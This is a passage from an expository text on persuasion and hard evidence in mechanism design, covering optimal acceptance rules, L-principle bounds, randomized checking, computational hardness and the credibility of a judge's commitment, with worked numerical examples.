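Glazer and Rubinstein also found three conditions under which some deterministic rule is optimal. First, each of the two facts is a number between 0 and 1, and all pairs are equally likely. Second, raising either number never turns a deserving speaker into an undeserving one. Third, the set of undeserving types is *convex*, which means that any type on a straight line between two undeserving types is also undeserving. The judge can then set a bar for each fact and accept anyone who clears at least one. The proof uses convexity to keep the L's from overlapping.

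If both bars are below 1, they are set where the odds are even, like the bar of 2/3 in the earlier example. When the facts must add up to c, both bars are 2c/3, so a standard of 1.2 gives bars of 0.8. The bars reach 1 when c is 1.5, and at that standard or higher the judge should refuse everyone.

When the set of undeserving types is not convex, checking at random can help the judge even if higher values are still better. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's 5-by-5 grids, the speaker is undeserving if either fact is 1 or if both are 2. The undeserving set is not convex, because (3, 3) deserves acceptance but lies halfway between (1, 5) and (5, 1). If the judge tosses a coin to decide which fact to check, (1, 1) always fails, since no deserving type shares either of her facts. Each of the other nine undeserving types passes half the time, for a total of 4.5 mistakes.

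Six L's show that this is the minimum. Three of them overlap:

- (5, 5), with (1, 5) and (5, 1);
- (2, 5), with (2, 2) and (1, 5);
- (5, 2), with (2, 2) and (5, 1).

Each undeserving type here appears twice, so any rule makes at least 1.5 mistakes on these L's. The deserving types (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 2) are the corners of three more L's that share no types with each other or with those above, so any rule makes at least three more mistakes on them. The total is at least 4.5, and a deterministic rule makes a whole number of mistakes, so it must make at least five. The judge makes exactly five by accepting anyone whose first fact is not 1.

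Changing only the type (2, 2) so that it deserved acceptance would still leave the undeserving set non-convex, but the coin and the deterministic rule would then each make four mistakes, the fewest possible. So convexity helps guarantee that the judge doesn't need a coin, but he may not need one even when the set isn't convex.

### Conversations and single statements

Sher extended the analysis from two facts to evidence of any kind. Each type has a set of items she could present, such as documents or answers to test questions, but she has time to present only one. The conversation has four steps:

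1. The speaker claims to be a certain type.
2. The judge either refuses her or asks for one item that this type would have. He may choose at random.
3. She presents an item.
4. He accepts her if it is the item he asked for and refuses her otherwise.

Checking a fact fits this pattern, because the judge can ask the speaker to prove that the fact has the value she claimed. Sher showed that a longer or more complicated exchange does no better if the speaker can present only one item in total.

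The best rule again comes from a linear program. Let q(x, e) be the probability that the judge asks for item e when the speaker claims to be type x. The program chooses these probabilities and the mistake chances μ to minimise the sum of p(x)μ(x), subject to

- μ(x) = 1 − the sum of q(x, e) over all of x's items, for every deserving type x;
- μ(y) ≥ the sum of q(x, e) over the items that x and y both have, for every undeserving type y and deserving type x;
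- μ(x) ≥ 0 and q(x, e) ≥ 0 throughout.

The equation covers a deserving speaker, who tells the truth and fails only if the judge refuses her outright. The inequality covers an undeserving speaker who claims to be x and succeeds whenever the judge asks for something she has.

If every q has to be 0 or 1, the same program gives the best rule for a speaker who only presents one item of her choice, with no conversation beforehand. The two situations differ only in whether the judge can ask questions at random. If the speaker can predict a question, the judge doesn't need to ask it, because she can present the answer at the start. Discussion therefore reduces mistakes only when the speaker can't predict the questions.

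In one of Sher's examples, each of three facts is 0 or 1, all eight types are equally likely, and the speaker deserves acceptance if the number of 1s is even. The best single-statement rule accepts anyone who can show a 0. It wrongly accepts the three types with exactly one 1, so the mistake probability is 3/8. In a conversation, the speaker claims a full set of values with an even number of 1s, and the judge then asks about one of the three facts, chosen uniformly at random. An undeserving speaker needs to lie about only one fact, so she passes with probability 2/3. Four of the eight types are undeserving, so the mistake probability falls to 1/3.

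No rule can bring the chance of a mistake below 1/3. Each deserving type has three undeserving types that differ from her in exactly one fact, and whichever fact the judge checks, two of the three match her on it. The three types' chances of being judged wrongly, plus twice hers, must therefore total at least 2. Adding this up over the four deserving types gives at least 8, with each undeserving type counted three times and each deserving type twice. Since no type is counted more than three times, the chances of a mistake across all eight types sum to at least 8/3, an average of at least 1/3.

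Two results from the two-fact problem do not extend to this example. A fair coin is no longer enough, because no fixed number of tosses can produce a probability of exactly 1/3, though a die can. The L-principle puts the minimum at 1/4, which no rule can reach, because it accounts for only two of the three imitators at a time. Sher proved that when a judge can check a fixed number of facts, the L-principle always gives the right answer only if the judge can check all but one.

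The best rule is also easier to find if the judge can choose at random. Computers can solve Sher's linear program efficiently, but the whole-number version is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Improving a deterministic rule one step at a time can also miss the best one. In Glazer and Rubinstein's testimony example with four possible accounts, a judge who accepts proof that either witness gave account 3 or 4 makes four mistakes. Adding or removing one account for one witness never lowers that number, but he would make only three mistakes if he also accepted account 2 from both witnesses.

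### Foresight and maximum flow

Sher identified a condition, called *foresight*, under which the judge gains nothing by choosing at random what to check. It requires each deserving type to have an item such that any undeserving type who has it also has everything else the deserving type could show. The speaker can then foresee that the judge will ask for this item, since no other would expose more undeserving types.

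The testimonies violate this condition. With the accounts labeled 1 and 2, a lawyer whose witnesses both gave account 1 can prove the first part of the claim, and one whose witnesses both gave account 2 can prove the second. Neither testimony is harder to forge than the other, so the judge does better if neither lawyer can predict which one will be checked.

Under foresight, the search for the best rule becomes a *maximum-flow problem*, which asks how much of something can pass through a network of pipes with limited capacities. Sher's example has eight types and six documents, labelled here a to f. The four deserving types are:

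| Deserving type | Probability | Documents | Hardest to forge | Undeserving types who have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/16 | a, b, c | a | 7, 8 |
| 2 | 2/16 | b, c | b | 6, 7, 8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | a, c, d, e | d | none |
| 5 | 2/16 | c, e | e | 8 |

The undeserving types are:

| Undeserving type | Probability | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/16 | c |
| 6 | 3/16 | b, c, f |
| 7 | 1/16 | a, b, c, f |
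| 8 | 3/16 | a, b, c, e |

We can link each deserving type to every undeserving type who has her hardest document. Such an impostor can copy her completely, and so can get at least the same chance of acceptance. The chance that the judge wrongly rejects the deserving type and the chance that the judge wrongly accepts the impostor must therefore add up to at least 1.

Each type can send or receive probability through the pipes, up to its own probability. Type 2 sends 2/16 to type 6, type 1 sends 1/16 each to types 7 and 8, and type 5 sends 2/16 to type 8, for a total of 6/16. Each bit of flow pairs a share of a deserving type with an equal share of an impostor, and the judge makes at least one mistake on every pair. His mistake probability is therefore at least 6/16 under any rule.

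The rule can also be found from the flow. The search starts from the deserving types that have some probability left to send, which are 1 and 4. Pipes lead from type 1 to types 7 and 8, and tracing the flow into type 8 backwards leads to type 5. The judge should accept exactly types 1, 4, 5, 7 and 8, which he can do by accepting documents a, d and e. He then wrongly refuses type 2 and wrongly accepts types 7 and 8, so the probability of a mistake is (2 + 1 + 3)/16, which matches the lower limit.

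The judge could not have found this rule by considering each document separately. Suppose he starts by accepting only d. Adding a would gain 3/16 by letting in type 1, but lose 4/16 by also letting in types 7 and 8. Adding e would gain 2/16 by letting in type 5, but lose 3/16 by also letting in type 8. Neither is worth adding alone. Adding both gains 5/16 and loses only 4/16, because the loss from type 8 is counted only once.

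A theorem by Ford and Fulkerson shows that the largest flow equals the smallest mistake probability the judge can achieve by always accepting some types and always refusing the rest. So under foresight, a deterministic rule is always optimal, and the judge does no better with a conversation than with a single statement.

### Drawing lots in courts and offices

Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, counts flipping a coin to decide a case among the most serious forms of judicial misconduct, yet courts routinely assign cases to judges by lottery. Because judges differ in competence and ideology, the draw must settle the outcome of some cases. Samaha defends these lotteries partly as a fair way to share out the limited supply of excellent judges. Lotteries can also serve as a form of scrutiny. Brennan-Marquez, Brown and Henderson (2024) argue that a trial lottery would "audit" law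 enforcement by revealing irregularities in how police investigate and prosecutors charge.

In the testimony example, the coin determines only which witness the judge questions, and the verdict depends on what that witness says. American law draws a similar distinction, according to Abramowicz (2025), in *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications*. The US Supreme Court has rejected "Trial by Formula", its term for trying a random sample of claims and extrapolating the results to the rest. Abramowicz reads its decisions as allowing randomly sampled evidence that can help resolve each person's claim, but not randomly sampled trials. The parallel is loose because those cases involve large groups of claimants, but a judge who questions one of two witnesses at random still decides the suspect's case on evidence about that suspect.

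Glazer and Rubinstein show that when an optimal rule tells the judge to choose at random between two checks, speakers have best replies that make both checks equally useful to him. With those replies, he would lose nothing by picking one himself on a single occasion. But if he made a habit of checking the same fact, speakers would learn to lie about the other.

Deterministic rules can be arbitrary too. The best one for the testimonies singles out account number 1 for no reason, and the best one for three facts ignores the third. Sher points out that there is always an optimal conversational rule that treats equivalent evidence alike, whereas without foresight the best deterministic rule may have to rely on distinctions irrelevant to the merits.

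The objection is harder to answer when one outcome of the coin toss is refusal. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, with eight values for one fact and seven for the other, every optimal rule leaves the outcome for at least one deserving type to chance. Samaha accepts that a ban on deciding cases by lot may be the best policy for fallible judges who need to keep the public's confidence, a concern that the model leaves out. An institution that bans all lots can at least calculate how many extra mistakes the ban causes. It causes four per hundred cases with ten possible testimonies, and two per hundred in the grid where convexity fails.

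## Rules for evidence that the speaker selects

The speaker often decides what the judge will see, as when a lobbyist with ten minutes chooses which two studies to hand over. The evidence is real, but the speaker picks what helps her and withholds the rest.

In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 model, each type of speaker has a list of statements she can make, and she makes one. Every statement is hard evidence, because it proves that she is one of the types who can make it. If she has time to show two documents, each pair counts as a single statement. A rule gives every statement a probability of acceptance, and she chooses the statement on her list with the highest probability. The model also covers evidence like the archaeologist's coin, which proves something only when he shows it.

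### Two favourable opinions out of five

Suppose five experts, Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, have each formed an opinion of the speaker's proposal. Each opinion is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, independently of the others, so there are 32 equally likely types. The judge wants to accept if at least three experts are in favour, which is true of 16 types. The speaker can present at most two favourable opinions.

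| What the judge requires | Undeserving types accepted | Deserving types refused | Mistakes in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is enough | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Any two favourable opinions | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two experts next to each other in the alphabet | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Two experts of the same gender | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A judge who accepts any two favourable opinions wrongly accepts all ten types of speaker with exactly two supporters. If he requires the two experts to be alphabetical neighbours, only four of those ten types can satisfy him, but he also wrongly rejects a speaker whose supporters are Alice, Christina and Edward. Requiring two experts of the same gender works better. Any three of the five experts include two women or two men, so every deserving speaker can comply. The only undeserving speakers who can comply are those whose two supporters are both women (three types) or both men (one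 type).

A version of the L-principle shows that four mistakes is the minimum. Take the speaker whose supporters are Alice, Beth and Christina. Whichever two she presents, some undeserving speaker has exactly those two supporters and can present them as well. The judge must therefore either refuse her or wrongly accept at least one of three undeserving types. The same is true of all ten types with exactly three supporters. Let A be the number of mistakes about these types and B the number about the types with exactly two. Adding the ten inequalities counts each type with two supporters three times, since any of the other three experts could complete the trio. This gives

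A + 3B ≥ 10.

If A + B were 3 or less, A + 3B could be at most 9. A deterministic rule makes a whole number of mistakes, so it must make at least four. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) also proved in *Debates and Decisions* that the only way to limit the mistakes to four is to divide the experts into a group of three and a group of two. Any three experts can form the larger group.

A judge who could question the speaker would do slightly better by asking her to name three supporters and then consulting two of them at random. A speaker with only two supporters has to invent the third, and she passes only if the judge consults the two real ones, which has probability 1/3. Ten types have only two supporters, so the judge makes 10/3 mistakes on average. The inequality also applies to random questioning, so no rule can do better.

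### Why a coin no longer helps

When the speaker selects the evidence, the judge can still use chance, but only to decide whether to accept what she shows him. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that with finitely many types, some deterministic rule is always optimal, so using chance this way never leads to fewer mistakes than the best deterministic rule.

The proof starts with any rule that leaves some acceptances to chance and removes the chance step by step. Let α be the lowest positive probability with which the rule accepts any statement, and suppose α is less than 1. Consider the types who cannot be accepted with a probability higher than α.

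- If the deserving types in this group are at least as probable as the undeserving ones, the judge can raise α to the next probability that the rule uses, or to 1 if there is none. Everyone in the group becomes more likely to succeed, and nobody else is affected.
- If the undeserving types are more probable, the judge can lower α to 0. Nobody in the group has a better statement to fall back on, so all of them now fail.

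Neither change increases the mistake probability, and each leaves the rule with one fewer value between 0 and 1. Repeating the step eventually produces a deterministic rule.

In the earlier models, the coin helped because the judge used it to test a claim. Here the speaker finishes presenting her evidence before the judge tosses the coin, and he learns nothing about her from the outcome.

### What the choice of evidence conveys

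*Pragmatics* is the branch of linguistics that studies what an utterance conveys beyond its literal content. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people interpret ordinary conversation by assuming the speaker is trying to cooperate. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that a listener cannot assume this when the speaker is trying to persuade him.

An example from the literature is an election with ten voters. A speaker who knows how all ten will vote mentions that three of them, a, d and g, support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, the listener will probably assume that these three represent the majority. But if the speaker wants the listener to believe that A will win, whether or not it is true, the same remark is a weak argument, because the speaker will have deliberately picked three supporters.

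The speaker's remark is weak evidence that A will win because she chose which supporters to name. Suppose each voter is equally likely to support either candidate, and A needs at least six votes. Before anyone speaks, A's chance of winning is 38%. If the speaker had picked three voters without regard to their views and all three supported A, the chance would rise to 77%. But a speaker who will name any three supporters she can find can do so 95% of the time, so her remark raises the chance only to 40%.

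A good rule makes the speaker's selection more informative. Taken literally, the news that Alice and Dan are in favour leaves a 7/8 chance that at least one of the other three experts agrees with them, which would make a majority. The same is true of the news that Alice and Beth are in favour. But under the rule that asks for two experts of the same gender, a speaker who presents Alice and Dan reveals that she could find neither two women nor two men in favour. She therefore has exactly two supporters, and the judge can be certain that refusing her is right. If she presents Alice and Beth, the chance that she deserves acceptance is 16/20, or 80%.

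The same reasoning explains why the judge sets the threshold at 2/3 rather than 1/2 in the example with two numbers that must add up to at least 1. If he picks a number himself and finds 0.6, the other number has a 60% chance of being at least 0.4. If the speaker always shows the higher of her two numbers and shows 0.6, the other number lies between 0 and 0.6 and has a one in three chance of being at least 0.4.

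A higher number is not always more persuasive. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, the speaker has three independent numbers between 0 and 1 and can show only one. She should be accepted if at least two are above 0.5. Showing a 0.9 is no better than showing a 0.6, because neither makes it more likely that another number is above 0.5. An optimal rule is to accept her if she shows that the first number is above 0.5, which is wrong in one case out of four.

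Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that we can understand the conventions of persuasion as if a designer had chosen them to minimise the listener's mistakes. They do not argue that the conventions arose in this way, and they describe the model as narrow. In their 2001 paper, they argue that we should expect to see rules in practice that people can describe with categories that come naturally to mind. Gender would be such a category for the five experts, even though it has no bearing on whose opinion is worth more.

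### Ranking signals of equal quality

A judge may want to know how likely a claim is to be true, not just whether to accept it. An investor, for instance, can invest more when he is more confident. *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) studies a speaker who can prove only some of what she knows. It shows that limiting her choice of what to disclose can make her disclosures more informative.

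In one interpretation of the model, given by Glazer and Rubinstein, the truth is either good or bad for the speaker, with equal probability. She sees several signals, each of which independently matches the truth with the same probability p, greater than 1/2. She wants the judge to think that the truth is good, and she can show him one signal but cannot forge it. The judge's rule should minimise the average probability that he assigns to the false possibility. The best rule puts the signals in a fixed order. If the speaker shows signal k, the judge takes this to mean that every earlier signal was unfavourable.

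Suppose there are three signals and p = 3/4. Since all signals are equally reliable, a favourable one and an unfavourable one cancel out.

| Favourable signal shown | What the judge infers | How often this happens | Probability that the truth is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | Signal 1 is favourable | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Signal 2 | 1 is unfavourable, 2 is favourable | 3/16 | 1/2 |
| Signal 3 | 1 and 2 are unfavourable, 3 is favourable | 3/32 | 1/4 |
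| None | All three are unfavourable | 7/32 | 1/28 |

The speaker does best to show the earliest favourable signal she has, so the judge's inference is correct. Showing signal 3 lowers his estimate from 1/2 to 1/4, even though the signal itself is favourable, but she shows it because silence would lower his estimate further.

To compare this rule with others, we calculate the average probability that the judge puts on the false possibility. When the speaker shows signal 1, he assigns 3/4 to good and 1/4 to bad. The truth is good with probability 3/4, in which case he has put 1/4 on the false possibility, and bad with probability 1/4, in which case he has put 3/4 on the false possibility. The average is 3/8. Averaging over all four rows of the table gives 0.331.

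If the judge treated all favourable signals alike, he would learn only whether the speaker had at least one. Any favourable signal would raise his estimate to 63%, and the average probability he assigned to the false possibility would be 0.379. He would do slightly better, at 0.375, if he always looked at signal 1 instead of letting her choose. If he could see all three signals, the figure would be 0.241.

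If the judge treats all signals alike, a favourable one is weaker evidence the more signals the speaker has to choose from. With ten signals, she has at least one favourable one 94% of the time even when the truth is bad, so showing one raises his estimate only from 50% to 51%. Under the ranking, showing signal 1 still raises it to 75%.

The ranking may not improve a simple yes-or-no decision. If both kinds of error are equally bad and there are three signals, a judge who uses the ranking is wrong in a quarter of cases, as often as one who looks only at signal 1. The ranking helps when the decision depends on how confident the judge is. Like dividing the experts by gender, it treats equally good evidence unequally, and it works only if the speaker and the judge both know the order in advance.

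### Why the best rule is hard to find

With five experts, finding the best rule means choosing which pairs to accept. Every trio of experts must include an accepted pair, or the judge will refuse a deserving speaker. But each accepted pair makes him accept one undeserving speaker, so he wants as few pairs as possible. This is a *covering problem*, in which we look for the smallest collection of items that meets every requirement on a list.

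Glazer and Rubinstein showed that every problem in their model with finitely many types has this form. They extend the idea of an L to mean a deserving type together with a group of undeserving types who, between them, can make every statement she can. The judge must be wrong about at least one member of every L. To find the best rule, we label each type 1 if the judge will be wrong about her and 0 if he will be right, choosing the labels so that every L contains at least one 1 and the total probability of the types labelled 1 is as small as possible. The judge then accepts a statement if some deserving type labelled 0 can make it and every undeserving type who can make it is labelled 1.

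There are ten pairs of experts, so a computer could try all 1,024 sets of acceptable pairs. With 50 separate documents, the number of possible sets exceeds a quadrillion. Sher proves that the problem is NP-hard by showing that it includes *set cover*, the classic problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element of a given collection.

We can see how this works with six deserving types, numbered 1 to 6, and three documents:

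- types 1, 2 and 3 have document A;
- types 4, 5 and 6 have document B;
- types 2, 3, 4 and 5 have document C.

One undeserving type also has document A, another has B, and a third has C. Sher's recipe gives each deserving type probability 6/39 and each undeserving type 1/39. Refusing even one deserving type is then worse than accepting all three undeserving ones, so the judge must accept at least one document from every deserving type. He should accept as few documents as possible, because each one also leads him to accept an undeserving type. The best choice is A and B, with a mistake probability of 2/39. A judge who started with the document that the largest number of deserving types have would choose C, and would then need A and B as well. The best choice is easy to find in an example this small, but a fast method that always found the judge's best rule would also solve every set cover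 problem, and no such method is known.

### Settling for a rule that is nearly the best

A judge might be content with a rule that comes close to the best one. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) studies how close a fast method can be guaranteed to get, measured by the judge's chance of being right. A judge who either accepts everyone or refuses everyone, whichever is better, is right at least half the time. Since no rule can be right more than 100% of the time, this choice always achieves at least half of the best possible chance.

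Hoefer and colleagues proved that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on one half is NP-hard. In the difficult cases, a rule exists that is almost always right, but a fast method may find only rules that are right about half the time. So no fast method can guarantee that the number of mistakes stays within a fixed multiple of the minimum, however large that multiple is, unless every NP-hard problem of this kind has a fast solution.

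The proof constructs a case in which accepting deserving speakers conflicts with refusing undeserving ones. The two kinds of speaker are equally probable. Each deserving speaker has a small collection of documents, and every possible collection occurs, so a judge who accepts only a few documents will refuse most deserving speakers. He therefore needs to accept many documents, but only ones that few undeserving speakers have. Finding such a set, even approximately, is a hard problem in the mathematics of networks, and the full proof uses a variant of this problem.

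Better guarantees are possible when each speaker has few items to choose from. If no speaker has more than two, Hoefer and colleagues can quickly find a rule whose chance of being right is at least 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the best possible. This covers a speaker who has two facts and may show one. Their method replaces each yes-or-no decision about an item with a direction in space, which makes the problem quick to solve, and then uses a random cut-off to turn the directions back into decisions. With at most three items per speaker, the guarantee falls to 53%.

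Even 91% can be a weak guarantee for a judge who cares about mistakes. If the best rule is right 99 times in 100, a rule guaranteed to do at least 91% as well may be right only 90 times, and so make ten mistakes for every one the best rule makes.

The optimal rule is easy to find in some cases. Under the foresight condition, the search becomes a maximum-flow problem. If only one type deserves acceptance, the judge can go through that type's items one at a time and find the one that would let in the fewest undeserving speakers. If every speaker can prove any true statement about her type, a deserving speaker can prove that she deserves acceptance, so the judge makes no mistakes.

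*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) finds similar obstacles in a related problem, where a principal can rely on an agent's proposal but must pay to inspect the options. Finding the best procedure is NP-hard, but a simpler one guarantees at least a third of the best achievable payoff. The paper leaves open how much the principal could gain by randomizing.

Selecting evidence can be computationally hard even without a conflict of interest. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), an algorithm chooses one feature of each case to show to a person, and its designer wants that person to decide well. Finding the best way to choose is NP-hard if the person draws inferences from the choice. Each feature then stands for the group of cases in which the algorithm would show it, so the designer has to sort the cases into groups whose members are as alike as possible,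 which is NP-hard even with two groups.

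## Why a binding promise often gains the judge nothing

The power to commit can never hurt the judge, because he could promise to do whatever he would do in an equilibrium without it, and the speaker would reply in the same way. In most problems of this kind the power also helps, because the best rule requires him to do something he would rather not do once the other party has acted. Glazer and Rubinstein describe it as "quite rare" for the designer of the best scheme to still want to obey it afterwards, but the designer would in both of their models of persuasion.

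In one example, a television host wants a guest with strong political views. The candidate is a hawk with probability 0.2, a dove with probability 0.2, a pretender with probability 0.3 and an ignorant person with probability 0.3. A hawk can talk like a hawk or stay silent, a dove can talk like a dove or stay silent, a pretender can do any of these, and an ignorant person can only stay silent. The host's best rule is to invite any candidate who takes a position, which is a mistake only if the candidate is a pretender.

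Whether the host would keep this promise depends on how the pretender behaves. If she always talks like a dove, 60% of candidates who do so are pretenders, and the host would rather turn them away. But she gets on the show whichever part she plays, so she loses nothing by tossing a coin to choose between dove and hawk. A candidate who talks like a dove is then a real dove with probability 0.2/0.35, or 57%, and the host is happy to invite her. The same is true for hawks. The host will keep his promise as long as the pretender plays each part at least a third of the time.

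The rule is therefore credible, because the judge follows it in an equilibrium. But there may also be worse equilibria. If every candidate stays silent, and the host believes that anyone who spoke would probably be the pretender, he invites nobody and makes a mistake with probability 0.4 instead of 0.3. So even when the best rule is credible, a judge who can't commit to it may need luck, or a shared understanding with the speaker, to reach the equilibrium in which he follows it.

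### How liars keep the judge to his rule

When the judge can check one of two facts, the weights that the dual program places on the L's also provide the speaker's side of the equilibrium. Glazer and Rubinstein turn these weights into a plan for lying:

- A deserving speaker tells the truth.
- For each L that contains an undeserving type x, she claims to be its deserving member with probability λ/p(x), where λ is the weight of that L.
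- With any probability left over, she admits her true type.

In the example of the lawyer who says that two testimonies conflict, each testimony can give one of three accounts, so there are nine types, each with probability 1/9. The dual puts a weight of 1/18 on each of the L's with corners (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). Type (1, 1) belongs to the L's with corners (1, 2) and (3, 1), so a lawyer of that type claims to be each corner half the time.

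When the judge hears the claim (1, 2), it is true with probability 1/2 and comes from (1, 1) or (2, 2) with probability 1/4 each. If he accepted or refused without checking, he would be wrong half the time. If he questions the first witness and accepts on hearing account 1, he is wrong only about (1, 1), a quarter of the time. If he questions the second and accepts on hearing account 2, he is wrong only about (2, 2), also a quarter of the time. He is therefore willing to toss a coin to choose which witness to question, as the optimal rule requires.

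To see why this works in general, take any deserving type m, and let w be the total weight of the L's with m at the corner. Three groups of speakers claim to be m:

- m herself, with probability p(m), which is at least w under the dual's constraints;
- undeserving types who share her first fact, with total probability w;
- undeserving types who share her second fact, with total probability w.

Refusing all of them adds p(m) to the judge's mistake probability, and accepting all of them adds 2w. Checking a fact exposes one group of impostors but not the other, so it adds w if he accepts everyone who passes. Every option adds at least w. Summed over all claims, his mistake probability against this speaker is therefore at least the sum of the weights, even if he can change his mind at every stage. By the duality theorem, that sum equals the optimal rule's mistake probability, so he gains nothing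 by departing from the rule.

The speaker must also be willing to lie in these proportions. If an undeserving type has some chance of acceptance under the optimal rule, every lie in the plan gives her the best chance she can get. If she has no chance, she loses nothing by lying.

The judge's willingness to follow his rule can depend on these hopeless liars. In the 5-by-5 grid where the speaker deserves acceptance if her facts add up to at least 7, the judge who asks for a 5 refuses (3, 4), who deserves acceptance. He is willing to refuse her because (3, 1) and (1, 4) always claim to be (3, 4), so the claim is true only a third of the time. Refusing it is wrong with probability 1/3, and checking either fact first would not reduce that probability, even if he then made the best decision. If (3, 1) and (1, 4) admitted the truth instead, the judge would believe any speaker who claimed to be (3,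 4) and would want to accept her. But if he made that exception, the other two would have a reason to copy her claim.

Real speakers may not lie often enough to support the equilibrium exactly. In the card experiment by Burdea and colleagues, a minority of speakers were honest, but this gave a judge little reason to abandon the stricter version of the theoretical rule, since doing so would have gained only about half a percentage point.

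Glazer and Rubinstein do not think a rule must be credible to be plausible, and they point out that their test for credibility is fairly weak. Under the test, a judge who hears a message that no type sends in equilibrium may hold any belief that would justify the response his rule prescribes.

### Redirecting the undeserving

Glazer and Rubinstein proved a stronger result for the case where the speaker chooses which evidence to show. With finitely many types, every optimal rule is credible, including rules that sometimes decide at random whether to accept.

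In the proof, travellers want to cross a river, and each type of traveller can use only certain bridges. An official wants to let some types cross and keep the others out, but he can only decide which bridges to open. Each bridge represents an item of evidence, and opening it means accepting that item.

Suppose the official has opened the best set of bridges, but more unwelcome than welcome travellers are using one of them. He would now like to close it. However, some of the unwelcome travellers may be able to use another open bridge, and they do not care which one they cross. We can redirect them to bridges where most travellers are welcome, and continue until no open bridge has an unwelcome majority.

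We could fail only if, in some group of open bridges, unwelcome travellers with no other open bridge to use outnumber the welcome ones. The official could then close the whole group and keep out more unwelcome travellers than welcome ones, so his original choice was not the best. A similar argument applies to closed bridges that would attract mostly welcome travellers. In the television example, the pretender is a traveller with two bridges, and her coin toss prevents an unwelcome majority on either one.

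### What a yes-or-no decision has to do with it

These results concern a judge who can only accept or refuse. Glazer and Rubinstein also gave an example with three possible decisions in which the best rule is not credible. Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, showed that the critical assumption is *concavity*, not the number of decisions.

A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph. Here the graph shows, for one type of speaker, how the judge's payoff depends on hers. If it is concave, the judge never prefers giving her a gamble to giving her a certain reward that she values equally. For example, suppose a manager wants to pay an employee exactly what she is worth, and doubling an error more than doubles the harm to him. He would rather pay her 50 than toss a coin between 40 and 60. With only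 two possible decisions, the graph is a straight line, which is concave. In the example with three decisions, the judge would most like to give one type the decision she likes best, but he would rather give her the one she likes least than the middle one. His payoff therefore dips in the middle, so the function is not concave.

Sher found that under concavity, the judge gains nothing from commitment or randomization. The judge can replace any gamble over rewards with a guaranteed reward that the speaker likes equally well, and be no worse off.

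*Alignment* helps explain the result about commitment. A problem is aligned if, under the optimal rule, the judge is indifferent among the speaker's best replies. This is always true of a yes-or-no decision, because all of a speaker's best replies give her the same chance of acceptance. Hancart (2025) notes in *The (No) Value of Commitment* that most results about commitment and evidence concern aligned problems.

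Alignment makes commitment unnecessary because the speaker has at least one best reply to the judge's optimal rule that leaves him with no temptation to abandon it. Suppose instead that every best reply tempted him. By the minimax theorem, a single alternative rule would then do better than the optimal rule against all of those replies. The judge could promise to follow the optimal rule almost all the time and the alternative occasionally. If he used the alternative rarely enough, a speaker with finitely many possible plans would still choose one of her old best replies, and the judge would do better than before. This is impossible because the original rule was optimal.

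Without concavity, this argument can fail. The speaker may value a gamble between the best and worst decisions as much as the middle decision, while the judge strongly prefers that she choose one of these options over the other. A slight change in the rule could then lead her to choose the one that is worse for him. Hancart proves that full alignment is not always required. If the speaker has finitely many plans, it is enough that the highest payoff the judge can get from a rule does not jump when he changes the optimal rule slightly.

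### Why the dean should not pay for bad news

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, studied a judge who chooses the size of a reward. The final version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2017. In their main example, a professor asks a dean for a salary. She wants as much as possible, while he wants to pay her what she is worth and minimises the average squared error. There are three types of professor:

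- with probability 1/4, she has good news, such as an accepted paper, and is worth 90;
- with probability 1/2, she has no evidence and is worth 60 on average;
- with probability 1/4, she has bad news, such as a rejected paper, and is worth 30.

A professor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. If the dean makes no promises, a professor with good news shows it and earns 90. One with bad news hides it and looks like a professor with no evidence. A third of the silent professors are worth 30 and the rest are worth 60, so the dean pays each of them the average, 50.

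Could he do better by promising a salary for each kind of evidence? The table compares four promises.

| Pay for bad news | Pay for silence | Pay for good news | What a professor with bad news earns | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 90 | 60, by staying silent | 225 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 450 |
| 55 | 50 | 90 | 55, by revealing it | 206 |
| 50 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 150 |

The first promise would be perfect if everyone were honest, but no one would reveal bad news. To learn it, the dean must pay at least as much for bad news as for silence, as in the third promise. But he wants to know who has bad news so that he can pay them less. Whenever he pays more for bad news than for silence, he can reduce his error by lowering the salary for bad news towards 30 or raising the salary for silence towards 60. The best promise therefore makes the two salaries equal, and the best common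 salary is 50, the same as he would pay without a promise.

Good news is different, because a professor who has it is worth more than one with nothing to show. The dean can therefore reward her for revealing it and still pay her the right salary.

### Telling the whole truth

In the general model, a speaker can tell what Hart and colleagues call the whole truth by presenting all her evidence, or she can tell a *partial truth* and pass as a type with less evidence. If she can pass as a second type, she can also pass as any type that the second type can pass as. Having more evidence does not necessarily make her worth more or less.

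Such problems can have several equilibria. To illustrate this, Hart and colleagues replace the professor with good news by two types. One has only an acceptance letter, is worth 102 and has probability 20%. The other has both an acceptance and a rejection letter, is worth 42 and has probability 5%. In one equilibrium, both show only the acceptance letter and earn 90, the probability-weighted average of their values. Everyone else says nothing and earns 50.

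But there is also an equilibrium in which no one shows anything and everyone earns 60, the average for all professors. The professor worth 102 doesn't show her acceptance letter because the dean would suspect her of hiding a rejection. If he thought this at least 70% likely, he would pay her no more than 60. Only a fifth of the professors with acceptance letters also have rejections, but since no one ever shows a letter, nothing contradicts his suspicion. The standard refinements that economists use to exclude implausible equilibria do not exclude this one. The dean's average squared error is 594 in this equilibrium, compared with 294 in the other.

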